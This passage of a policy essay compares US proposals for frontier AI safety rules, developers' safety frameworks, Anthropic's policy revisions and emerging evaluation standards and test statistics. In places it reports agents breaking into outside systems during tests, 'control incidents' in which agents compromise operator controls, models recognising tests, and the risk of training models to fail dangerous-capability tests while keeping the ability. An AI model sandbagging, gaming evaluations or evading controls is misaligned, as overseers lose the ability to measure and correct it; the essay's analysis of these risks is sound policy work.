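The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026 by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, goes further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, and if necessary 30 more, to review a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would have to supply information about its own safety tests. It could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the agency would in effect decide what counts as safe enough for each model. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

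The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had already found this weakness in another framework, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind them only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The Gottheimer bill has the same weakness. If the NSA could complete only four thorough reviews in a busy season and companies submitted ten models, the other six could be released unreviewed.

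The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, relies on private verifiers. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that each very large developer would hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and protections achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This looks much like adequacy assurance, which ARI would reserve for the government.

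Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal is closer to ARI's. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), continuous testing by government and independent experts, and independent audits before a developer may release a covered model. Auditors would check whether the developer meets federal safeguards, which goes further than the September accord.

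| Proposal | Who would decide what is safe enough | Who would test or examine |
|---|---|---|
| ARI blueprint | Federal regulator sets the minimum; developers may promise more | Developer and government examiners; private verifiers may join later |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developer; no pass mark | Energy Department; developer's tests neither required nor forbidden |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through recommendations on each model | NSA, which also receives information on the developer's tests |
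| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifier judges whether risk is acceptable | Private verifier assesses the developer's framework and protections |
| Cantwell framework | NIST | Government and independent experts; auditors before release |

None of these proposals would end the testing of individual models, and serious advocates of binding standards don't seem to want that. ARI's thresholds depend on such testing because they consist of test results and observed behaviour. Even the heads of the leading companies accept outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so much of the remaining disagreement is about who sets the limit and who can stop a release.

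Congress has passed none of the bills, and any still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a broader draft in September, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. ARI and its allies oppose overriding state laws unless the federal rule is at least as protective. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is reworking her bill to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

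### Whether a floor that cannot fall locks in mistakes

Regulators will get some rules wrong when the technology is this new. In July 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball warned in the Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done* that a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. Wheeler concedes that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know. If regulators can only raise the minimum standard, their mistakes might stay in it.

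ARI replies that the rule protects the margin of safety, while the regulator may relax the technical requirements as safety science improves. Suppose the minimum standard requires Halden to have a person review every suspicious cyber request, and a new classifier then does this better than the reviewers. The regulator could drop the requirement for human review, because the public would be no less safe. This is a good answer for requirements that better technology has made obsolete.

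ARI's rule works less well when the original requirement was a mistake. Suppose the regulator allows models to break into a practice network in at most 10% of runs, then discovers that a setup error made the network far too easy to break into, so the limit was stricter than intended. If the regulator repairs the network and keeps the 10% limit, models that are better at attacking will pass, and the margin of safety will shrink. Read literally, the rule forbids the repair. The blueprint also bars developers from deploying systems that show "previously prohibited behavior". If an early standard banned models from writing working exploits, and defenders later turned out to need them, the regulator might be unable to lift that ban either.

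Congress could still amend the law, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But nine years is a long time in this field; nine years before 2026, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model.

ARI mainly wants to stop developers from weakening their own commitments at will. A federal minimum would prevent most of that even if the regulator could lower it after publishing its evidence and facing a challenge in court. This power would expose the regulator to more industry pressure, and someone who worries mainly about that pressure could reasonably prefer ARI's version, which the regulator couldn't lower. Still, a minimum that the regulator can correct in public seems better than one it can't, at least while the tests are so unsettled.

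### Whether officials would abuse an emergency power

The government could use a power to halt a model within hours to punish a company that had displeased the president, or to favour its rival. Even a short delay is expensive, because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, as Hyperdimensional points out.

ARI answers by pointing to the limits in its plan: named officials, criteria set in statute, the 72-hour time limit, and the requirement to show evidence to a court. It also compares the plan with what the government already does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that informal negotiations ended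 both restrictions within weeks. They cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

The comparison favours ARI's plan. The government can already stop a release, and a company that faces an order under the plan would at least know the grounds and be able to challenge them before a judge. But the new power would not automatically replace the old one. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against domestic releases, an administration could choose whichever tool drew less scrutiny. A company with a launch next week may also give in to a threat, which a court cannot review unless it becomes an order.

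The 72-hour limit is also weaker than it seems, because once the government files its request, the order continues until the court rules or a fixed period runs out. ARI doesn't say how long that period is. Three weeks would be tolerable, but six months could take up most of a model's commercial life. A statute would have to set the length and stop officials from reissuing an order that had just lapsed. The FRONTIER Act has a different 72-hour rule, which requires a private verifier to report an imminent catastrophic risk within that time to the secretary who can issue an emergency order. Requiring such a report before any order would make it harder to pass off a political order as a technical one, but it would also slow the process somewhat.

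Another clause in the blueprint may be more worrying than the emergency order. ARI wants developers' frameworks to include conditions for stopping. For example, if someone disputes whether a protection is adequate, the developer should halt development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. This halt has no 72-hour limit, so if the regulator could start such a dispute on its own, it could hold back a model for as long as the dispute lasted, without declaring an emergency.

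## The case for letting developers' measurements lead

Opponents of an early binding limit argue that nobody yet knows enough to write a good one, and that developers are best placed to find out. Under their approach, developers would keep designing their own tests and choosing their own thresholds. They would publish the results, outsiders would check them, and legislators would later use them to write firmer rules. Most people who hold this view want some rules, and they disagree with ARI mainly about what has to come first.

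### Why developers might measure better

A developer has access to the model before anyone else, and it also has the training records, the people who built the model, and the version without safeguards. When OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included the answers to a public benchmark, it built a replacement benchmark and still finished its assessment within four weeks. A regulator with a fixed list of tests would have had to notice the problem and then change the list.

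Even a developer's own rules about testing can go out of date quickly. Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) describes problems from the first year. The policy required a round of tests every three months, which rushed the testers, and one round finished three days late. It also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic's techniques couldn't predict such a margin with any confidence. The company had also replaced some of the tasks named in the policy with ones it thought better, arguably without making the required policy change.

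In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six and stopped naming its tests in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the company's most accurate tests change often. If a statute had set the three-month interval, a legislature would have had to amend it. This is fairly good evidence that early rules about method become outdated, though it comes from a company explaining why it had fallen short of its own rules.

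### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

California adopted this reasoning after a stricter bill failed. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have created new liability for harm from AI and required developers to be able to shut their models down. The state then spent a year rethinking its policy, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) recount in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, based its principles on "trust but verify", and Senate Bill 53 became law three months later.

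In the Carnegie report of November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues describe the problem this approach was meant to solve as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report proposes starting with rules that produce evidence. Companies would design and disclose because they hold much of the expertise, public bodies would verify, and the evidence would shape the next set of rules.

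Suppose California had to decide today whether to limit Halden's models to a 10% success rate on a practice network. It would have little idea whether 10% was strict or lax, or whether success on that network predicted anything about real attacks. If Halden and its rivals published their tests and incidents for two years, the state could see which tests had predicted real break-ins and set a limit on one of those. A disclosure requirement is also easier to undo than a ban if it turns out to be a mistake.

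The dilemma isn't in itself a reason to wait, though, and waiting has become riskier. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. Gathering evidence first works best when small accidents come before large ones. If the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe, the approach will have failed in its purpose.

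The case for letting developers' measurements lead also depends on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement to news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie paper partly agrees, and recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Until that happens, California mostly has to trust developers.

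Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organisations it concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, works at the California office that receives the companies' reports. All three finished their work on the report before moving. Their moves suggest that few people have the expertise and that companies can easily hire those who do, though this doesn't refute the argument.

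Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 should be followed by further rules, so the approach also depends on those rules being adopted. The first real test may be the recommendations Newsom released eight days after their report, under which the state would set baseline standards. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on them, but that the legislature was not due back until 7 December. If California adopts the recommendations, "trust but verify" will have worked roughly as intended, and developers' thresholds will no longer lead in the state.

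### Audited promises

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would rely less on new law. Its technology analyst Juan Londoño welcomed the September accord as a step towards self-regulation but said it left questions open. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, defends a system in which companies make public, voluntary commitments and outside auditors check them. The commitments would have some legal force because federal law already forbids companies to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can therefore act against a company that breaks its promises, whether or not another law required them.

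Suppose Halden advertises that its safeguards stop 97 percent of jailbreaks, and its auditor finds that they stop 80 percent. Halden has to correct the claim or risk a deception case, even though no statute requires a 97 percent rate. This arrangement can also keep up with the technology, because a company can promise something better as soon as it knows how to do it. Londono warns in the *Washington Examiner* that rigid rules could stifle AI before anyone fully understands its benefits.

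But consumer protection law punishes only false promises, so it doesn't stop a company from promising little. Halden could promise to stop just 60 jailbreaks in 100, say only that it "aims" to stop most of them, or openly withdraw its promise before breaking it. The FTC would have little basis for a case in any of these situations, and a company that feared a lawsuit would have a reason to promise less.

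FTC commissioner Mark Meador thinks self-regulation in online advertising needs a neutral third party to work, one that has the industry's support and can refer cases to the FTC, according to AdExchanger's *Hot Takes From FTC Commissioner Mark Meador On Cookies*. His example is the National Advertising Division, which reviews advertisers' claims and refers those who refuse to correct misleading ones. The accord creates no such body, and its auditors report to the company's own board. Meador also worries that large companies may use self-regulation to keep out new competitors.

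Cato's argument against relying on government testers seems stronger. In August, after the White House kept the details of its voluntary testing framework secret, the Cato Institute (2026) pointed out that independent scholars could not check the process or even learn who the evaluators were. People may suspect favouritism if the government clears a model, or a grudge if it holds one back. A developer's system card can be selective, but outsiders can at least read and dispute it. Still, the government could meet much of this objection by publishing more about its testing.

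### What twelve companies already measure

Developers had begun to agree on what to test before any law required it. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. They most commonly cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, though only six cover automated AI research. All twelve describe protections for released models, and eleven describe security against theft of the model's weights.

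This is probably the best evidence that developers' practice can lead. Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that these frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But they note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so copying may explain the agreement as much as independent judgement does. If twenty companies promised a framework and METR could find only twelve a year and a half later, at least eight had not kept their promise.

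The frameworks agree much less on how much danger is too much. For biological weapons, the companies don't even compare their models with the same thing:

| Company | What the threshold describes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
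| Amazon | Help that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other publicly available research and tools |
| xAI | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No comparison; a limit for release |

A new model might give a novice exactly as much help as older models already on the market. That could be a great deal of help compared with the tools of 2021, or with no generative AI, but no additional help compared with what is publicly available now. OpenAI and Amazon could therefore run the same test, get the same score, and disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold. xAI's figure differs again because it depends on whether the model refuses as well as on what it knows.

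The cyber thresholds vary in much the same way. Magic, a company that builds coding models, asks whether a model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. Meta asks, among other things, whether a model can find flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Amazon and Microsoft look at how much a model helps less skilled attackers. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in the version of its policy that METR surveyed, only a promise to investigate, and according to Williams and Freund the next version removed the references to cyber operations. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, so a company can keep measuring a danger without saying what result would make it stop.

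Only seven of the twelve frameworks say that the company will try to draw out a model's full ability when testing it. That effort may matter more than the wording of the thresholds, because a company that doesn't try very hard can get results below almost any threshold.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

The main objection to this view is that a developer can change a threshold that becomes inconvenient. Critics most often have in mind version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the commitment, implied in earlier versions, to pause development or release if the company could not keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low.

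The new policy has one list of protections that Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. Protection of model weights against theft by states moved to the second list. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on that list "unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, but has not yet matched those competitors' protections. Both situations seem likely to be rare.

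Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The second reason, which Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause.

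Critics were not persuaded, and the blogger Zvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first but became more favourable. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections, and that since the policy's second version a footnote had allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They thought the company would probably never have paused, and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

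On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later, and the timing looks bad. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had previously defined the next level up in roughly the same way. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, which it no longer commits to doing.

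An innocent explanation is that a threshold nobody can measure is a poor one. Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its announcement, although its policy did not require one. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer changed a threshold because it found a better one or because it was about to cross the old one. SB 53 doesn't solve this, because it lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes a justification.

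Not every revision weakened the policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. In them, Anthropic must give its view of the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares oversight of the company with the board, request outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months.

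Other companies revise their policies too. By December 2025, METR was quoting the second version of OpenAI's framework and the third of Google DeepMind's, and all twelve companies had provided for updates. OpenAI's second version had no finished list of safeguards for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI said in it that it would halt further development until it had specified them. By the time it released Astra, its first model at that level, OpenAI had to have decided for itself which safeguards were enough.

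Anthropic's defence of its revision is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers' thresholds should lead. If competition prevents even a willing company from keeping a strict limit by itself, someone has to impose the limit on every company, as Wheeler and ARI say. Williams and Freund conclude similarly that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. This collective action problem is a much weaker objection to developers designing the tests. In the revision, Anthropic promised less about what it would do after a bad result, but it promised to report more about its results.

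### What this view concedes to standards

Developers now accept that the law should require disclosure, and some want it to require more. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI supports SB 53 and wants the state to also require companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential data. This describes the Hugging Face break-in quite closely, which the law's current definition of an incident may not cover. OpenAI is not neutral here, since California's attorney general is suing it over those attacks, according to Wiblin.

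OpenAI would also accept compulsory government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology found that under OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. OpenAI argues in the blueprint that many pieces of the framework already exist, including CAISI's evaluations and the three state laws.

Private checks raise the problem of who pays. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's new law on AI auditors, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluators. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic may not choose a reviewer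 with a financial interest in the company, and it should avoid one whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

The largest concession, in the same document, is that Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether each argument is good enough. Developers would still run the tests and write the arguments. Until such a system exists, Anthropic suggests that standards bodies or auditors could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

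## The case for standards on how models are measured

Neither a legal limit nor a company's own threshold means much until people agree on how to run the test. Some specialists therefore see standards and developers' measurements as complements. Common standards would set how testers measure a model and what they report, but someone would still have to measure each new model.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

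In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, divides the governance of frontier AI into the three parts of his title. He wrote the essay while the EU was still drafting its Code of Practice, so no later than July 2025. By standards he means a detailed, agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable systems. Incentives are whatever makes a company follow the standards. He would like Congress to fine violators while encouraging companies to report their mistakes honestly, and he would like private pressure too, such as lower insurance premiums for companies that meet a higher bar. Evidence is what lets competitors, governments and the public believe that a company is following the standards.

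A standard, an incentive to meet it, and evidence of the results are each inadequate without the other two. Suppose the standard is a 10% limit on break-ins by Halden 5, the invented model from earlier sections. Without an incentive, Halden can ignore the limit. With a large fine but no evidence, the regulator has to trust Halden's account of the result, and a larger fine gives Halden more reason to make that result look better than it was. If Halden publishes all its runs but there is no standard, everyone can see that the model broke in 18 times out of 29 with its safeguards off, but nobody can say whether that is acceptable.

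Brundage wants evidence from three sources, because each has gaps. A company can publish its own results. Outsiders can assess the model through the ordinary product or in a full audit that covers training data and internal documents. Employees can report problems if the law or company policy protects them, and the better the protection, the more outsiders can infer when employees report nothing.

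This evidence has to come from the model and the people who built it, so no standard can supply it. Brundage thinks that society needs more than his three parts, including better safety techniques and ways to share information about incidents.

### What companies' frameworks leave out

In October 2025, the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues on how far existing standards could help. It compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI.

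The companies' frameworks were more advanced than the general standards on matters specific to frontier AI, such as capability thresholds. Some frameworks use a quick test to decide whether a model needs a deeper one. The general standards rarely include anything like this. ISO 31000 doesn't prescribe any technique for analysing risk. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, which is longer than most frontier models stay on the market.

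The standards were better than the companies' frameworks at connecting test results to risk. They require an organisation to define risk, usually as some combination of a harm's severity and likelihood, and to turn its findings into an estimate of both. The frameworks mostly go straight from a test result to a decision about safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues also found little explanation of why a company set a threshold where it did, and no way to tell whether the same tier in two risk areas represented the same amount of risk.

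Aviation standards limit catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers can connect a component test to that limit by estimating how often the component fails and what happens when it does. By contrast, OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes what a model can do, but nobody can use it to work out how many serious attacks to expect.

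ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences between the two could create hazards. This rule would suit AI rather well, because developers often argue that a new model is close enough to an older one to need less testing, and their frameworks don't make clear whether they examine the differences in this way. Under such a rule, if Halden 5 had a longer memory and new software tools, Halden would have to consider how each could help an attacker before relying on its tests of Halden 4.

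Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of document. They compared only what companies had published. Companies may do more in private, and Anthropic has since begun to publish its view of overall risk. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that existing standards could replace developers' tests. A company could satisfy ISO 31000 with a weak test if it documented why it chose that test.

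### What official testers advise

Government institutes have sometimes tested models in different ways. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for British testing but objected that the UK institute and its American counterpart lacked common methods.

The institutes have since begun writing down their methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on testing language models with benchmarks, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft's principles include making results comparable between models, keeping test conditions close to real use, and controlling costs. NIST has a companion report, AI 800-3, on the statistics.

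In July, an international network of institutes from nine countries and the EU built on that draft in its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. It advises them to first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure, then check that the chosen questions measure that ability.

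NAAIMES also warns that testers often adjust their prompts and settings using the same questions on which they later report results, which can make a model look better than it is. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 questions, the sets could contain 3, 75 and 22. Basing the final score on fewer questions makes it less certain. If the model answers 11 of the final 22 correctly, the 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 72%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with few questions would probably have to depart from them.

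Testers can use common methods without giving every model the same prompt. NAAIMES calls for scoring every model's answers by the same criteria, but a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. Testers who want to know the most each model can do may therefore prompt models differently, provided they document each change and its effect.

The remaining advice would make it easier for someone else to check a result. Testers should:

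- run each question several times and report the uncertainty
- record the model version, the settings, and whether safeguards were on
- keep full logs, including those of any AI model that graded the answers
- look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online
- report any sign that the model knew it was in a test, without treating the absence of such signs as proof that it didn't

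The document doesn't cover tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. It also leaves out agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task, though many of its practices apply to them. Halden's practice network is an agentic test, and so were several of the tests that mattered most for Astra. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

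Even so, the document could matter in Europe, where the standards bodies still have to write the AI Act's testing protocols. Until they do, the network's advice gives the AI Office a more concrete idea of what makes an evaluation valid and reproducible.

### Rules for the test itself

A capable agent can do real damage during a test, as several incidents in 2026 showed. On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially risks that arise while a model is in development. The institute offered to work with developers on new technical practices. It wants these to be voluntary but thinks they could later inform formal standards.

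According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had already tightened controls on internet access in its own tests, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. Tighter controls may cause a test to underestimate what a model can do, because the institute had given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. A method standard would therefore have to specify how much access to allow.

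Four days after the institute's October post, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They wrote them mainly for organisations that run agents on long tasks with little supervision, as National Law Review explains. The practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting:

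| Stage | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents as little access as possible, and expect them to find any gaps. Assess the risk, and start only when leadership accepts it. |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its software and the network. Attack the monitors to see whether they hold. |
| Respond | Shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones. Preserve the model's weights and logs, and have humans verify the key facts. |
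| Recover | Rebuild from clean copies. Check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. |
| Report | Tell anyone whose systems the agents compromised, meet legal reporting duties, and share further details with the government voluntarily. |

One piece of advice specific to AI is that if an incident happens during training, the developer should make sure the recovery doesn't reward the behaviour or teach the model to hide it.

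The three agencies also define an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use in place of AI. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an outsider tricks the agent with a malicious prompt, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count. Nobody has to be hurt, which makes the definition broader than most of California's. A separate term covers near misses. If every developer used these definitions, a regulator could compare the number of incidents at two companies, which is difficult while each company decides what an incident is.

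Executive Gov reports that the practices draw on established guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on the government's experience testing frontier models. The practices are not legal requirements, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If courts took that view, companies would have an incentive to follow the practices even without legislation from Congress.

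### What a limit means after ten attempts

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly at multi-step simulated cyberattacks. The model finished one attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. If a law had limited the success rate to 50%, the model would seem to pass with 30%.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95% interval for its true rate is about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 65%, a tester would see three or fewer successes about 2.5% of the time, and at 7%, three or more would be about equally rare. A model with a true rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times in about 17% of such tests (176/1,024).

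Whether the model passes therefore depends on who has to prove what. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 50%, the model can succeed at most once in ten attempts. If the regulator must show with the same confidence that the rate is above 50%, the model must succeed at least nine times. With two to eight successes, neither can prove its case. A standard that gives only the 50% figure doesn't specify who has the burden of proof.

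More runs would help. Nine successes in 30 is also a rate of 30%, but it would be enough to show that the true rate is below 50%. Six in 20 would just miss. Lower limits need many more runs:

| Limit on the success rate | Runs needed if none succeeds | Runs needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

*(Each entry is the smallest number of runs that shows a rate below the limit with 95% confidence.)*

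The 10% row gives the 29 clean runs that Halden needed. For a severe harm, a government might well want a limit nearer 1%, which would require 299 clean runs, and that would be expensive for a task that takes hours. The government could accept less confidence or use the test as one part of a larger argument for safety. Either choice seems defensible, but the government should state its choice in the standard.

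The standard must also fix the number of runs in advance and require the developer to report all of them. A model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 5% chance of getting through 29 runs without a success. If Halden could run ten batches of 29 and report only the best, it would have about a 38% chance of getting at least one batch with no successes.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. If a model's true success rate is 30% per attempt and the standard allows three attempts, the model succeeds at least once about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7^3). NAAIMES advises testers to choose the measure that fits their purpose and to state which one they used. For a limit on cyberattacks, a measure that allows several attempts is probably closer to the real danger, as it was with Halden's jailbreaks.

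All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, and they cover only one simulated network. A thousand runs would give a very precise success rate for that network but would be weak evidence about other networks. This distinction is central to NIST's AI 800-3, which estimates "generalized accuracy", or how well a model would do on the wider range of questions that a benchmark represents. Executive Gov notes that this can differ from accuracy on the benchmark itself and needs a different calculation. NIST tried its statistical method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that the method could often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Testing models against a limit on cyber ability would similarly require several networks as well as many runs.

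### Whether developers will train to the test

Once developers know which test decides whether they can release a model, they have a reason to prepare the model for it, and more so the more widely the test applies. With most benchmarks, this means teaching the model the answers so that it scores high. With a test of dangerous ability, the developer wants a low score, so it could train the model to refuse or fail the known tasks while leaving the ability intact.

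A standard for measurement methods can specify which ability to test, how many runs to do, what level of confidence is required and what to report, while letting testers write new tasks for each model. But new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the same limit may become stricter or looser. Testers would have to run both old and new tasks on some of the same models to compare how difficult the tasks are.

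Another answer is to keep the questions secret. NIST began a programme to do this in July 2026, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Organisations with unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on data the developers have never seen, scores them all the same way, and publishes the results with a measure of uncertainty. Developers can't train on the answers or choose a flattering score to publish.

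The programme is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and its first phase will accept very few more tests and models. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the initial tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, none of which measures a dangerous ability. Participation is voluntary. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security for sensitive but unclassified data, so tests with classified weapons questions would still have to run elsewhere.

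Keeping test questions secret also has limits that a larger programme wouldn't remove. A developer can train on similar questions without seeing the hidden ones, and NAAIMES notes that familiarity with a benchmark's format alone can raise scores. A developer that may submit many versions of a model can keep the changes that improve its score and so learn about the test indirectly. Limiting submissions would reduce this problem. Hidden questions also don't protect against a model that recognises a test and behaves differently.

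Outsiders can't check questions they can't see. A hidden test may contain wrong answers or measure the wrong thing, and fewer people can notice. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, says that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. It recommends publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. This seems about right for questions about weapons, though the government would still need some independent experts to inspect the withheld material.

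If a tester sends secret questions to a developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them. But if the developer hands over the model instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. According to Executive Gov, CAISI has been working with OpenMined on tests that would let a tester measure a model even when its owner can't share it and the tester can't share the benchmark.

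## Whether a standard written in advance can cover a new model

People have to write a standard before they have seen most of the models it will apply to. ARI responds that a regulator can revise its minimum on a fixed cycle. Those who would let developers lead reply that a limit may be out of date before anyone has agreed on it. Part of the disagreement is about how long a standard takes to write and how long a test stays useful once models begin to take it, both of which can be measured.

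### How long a standard takes
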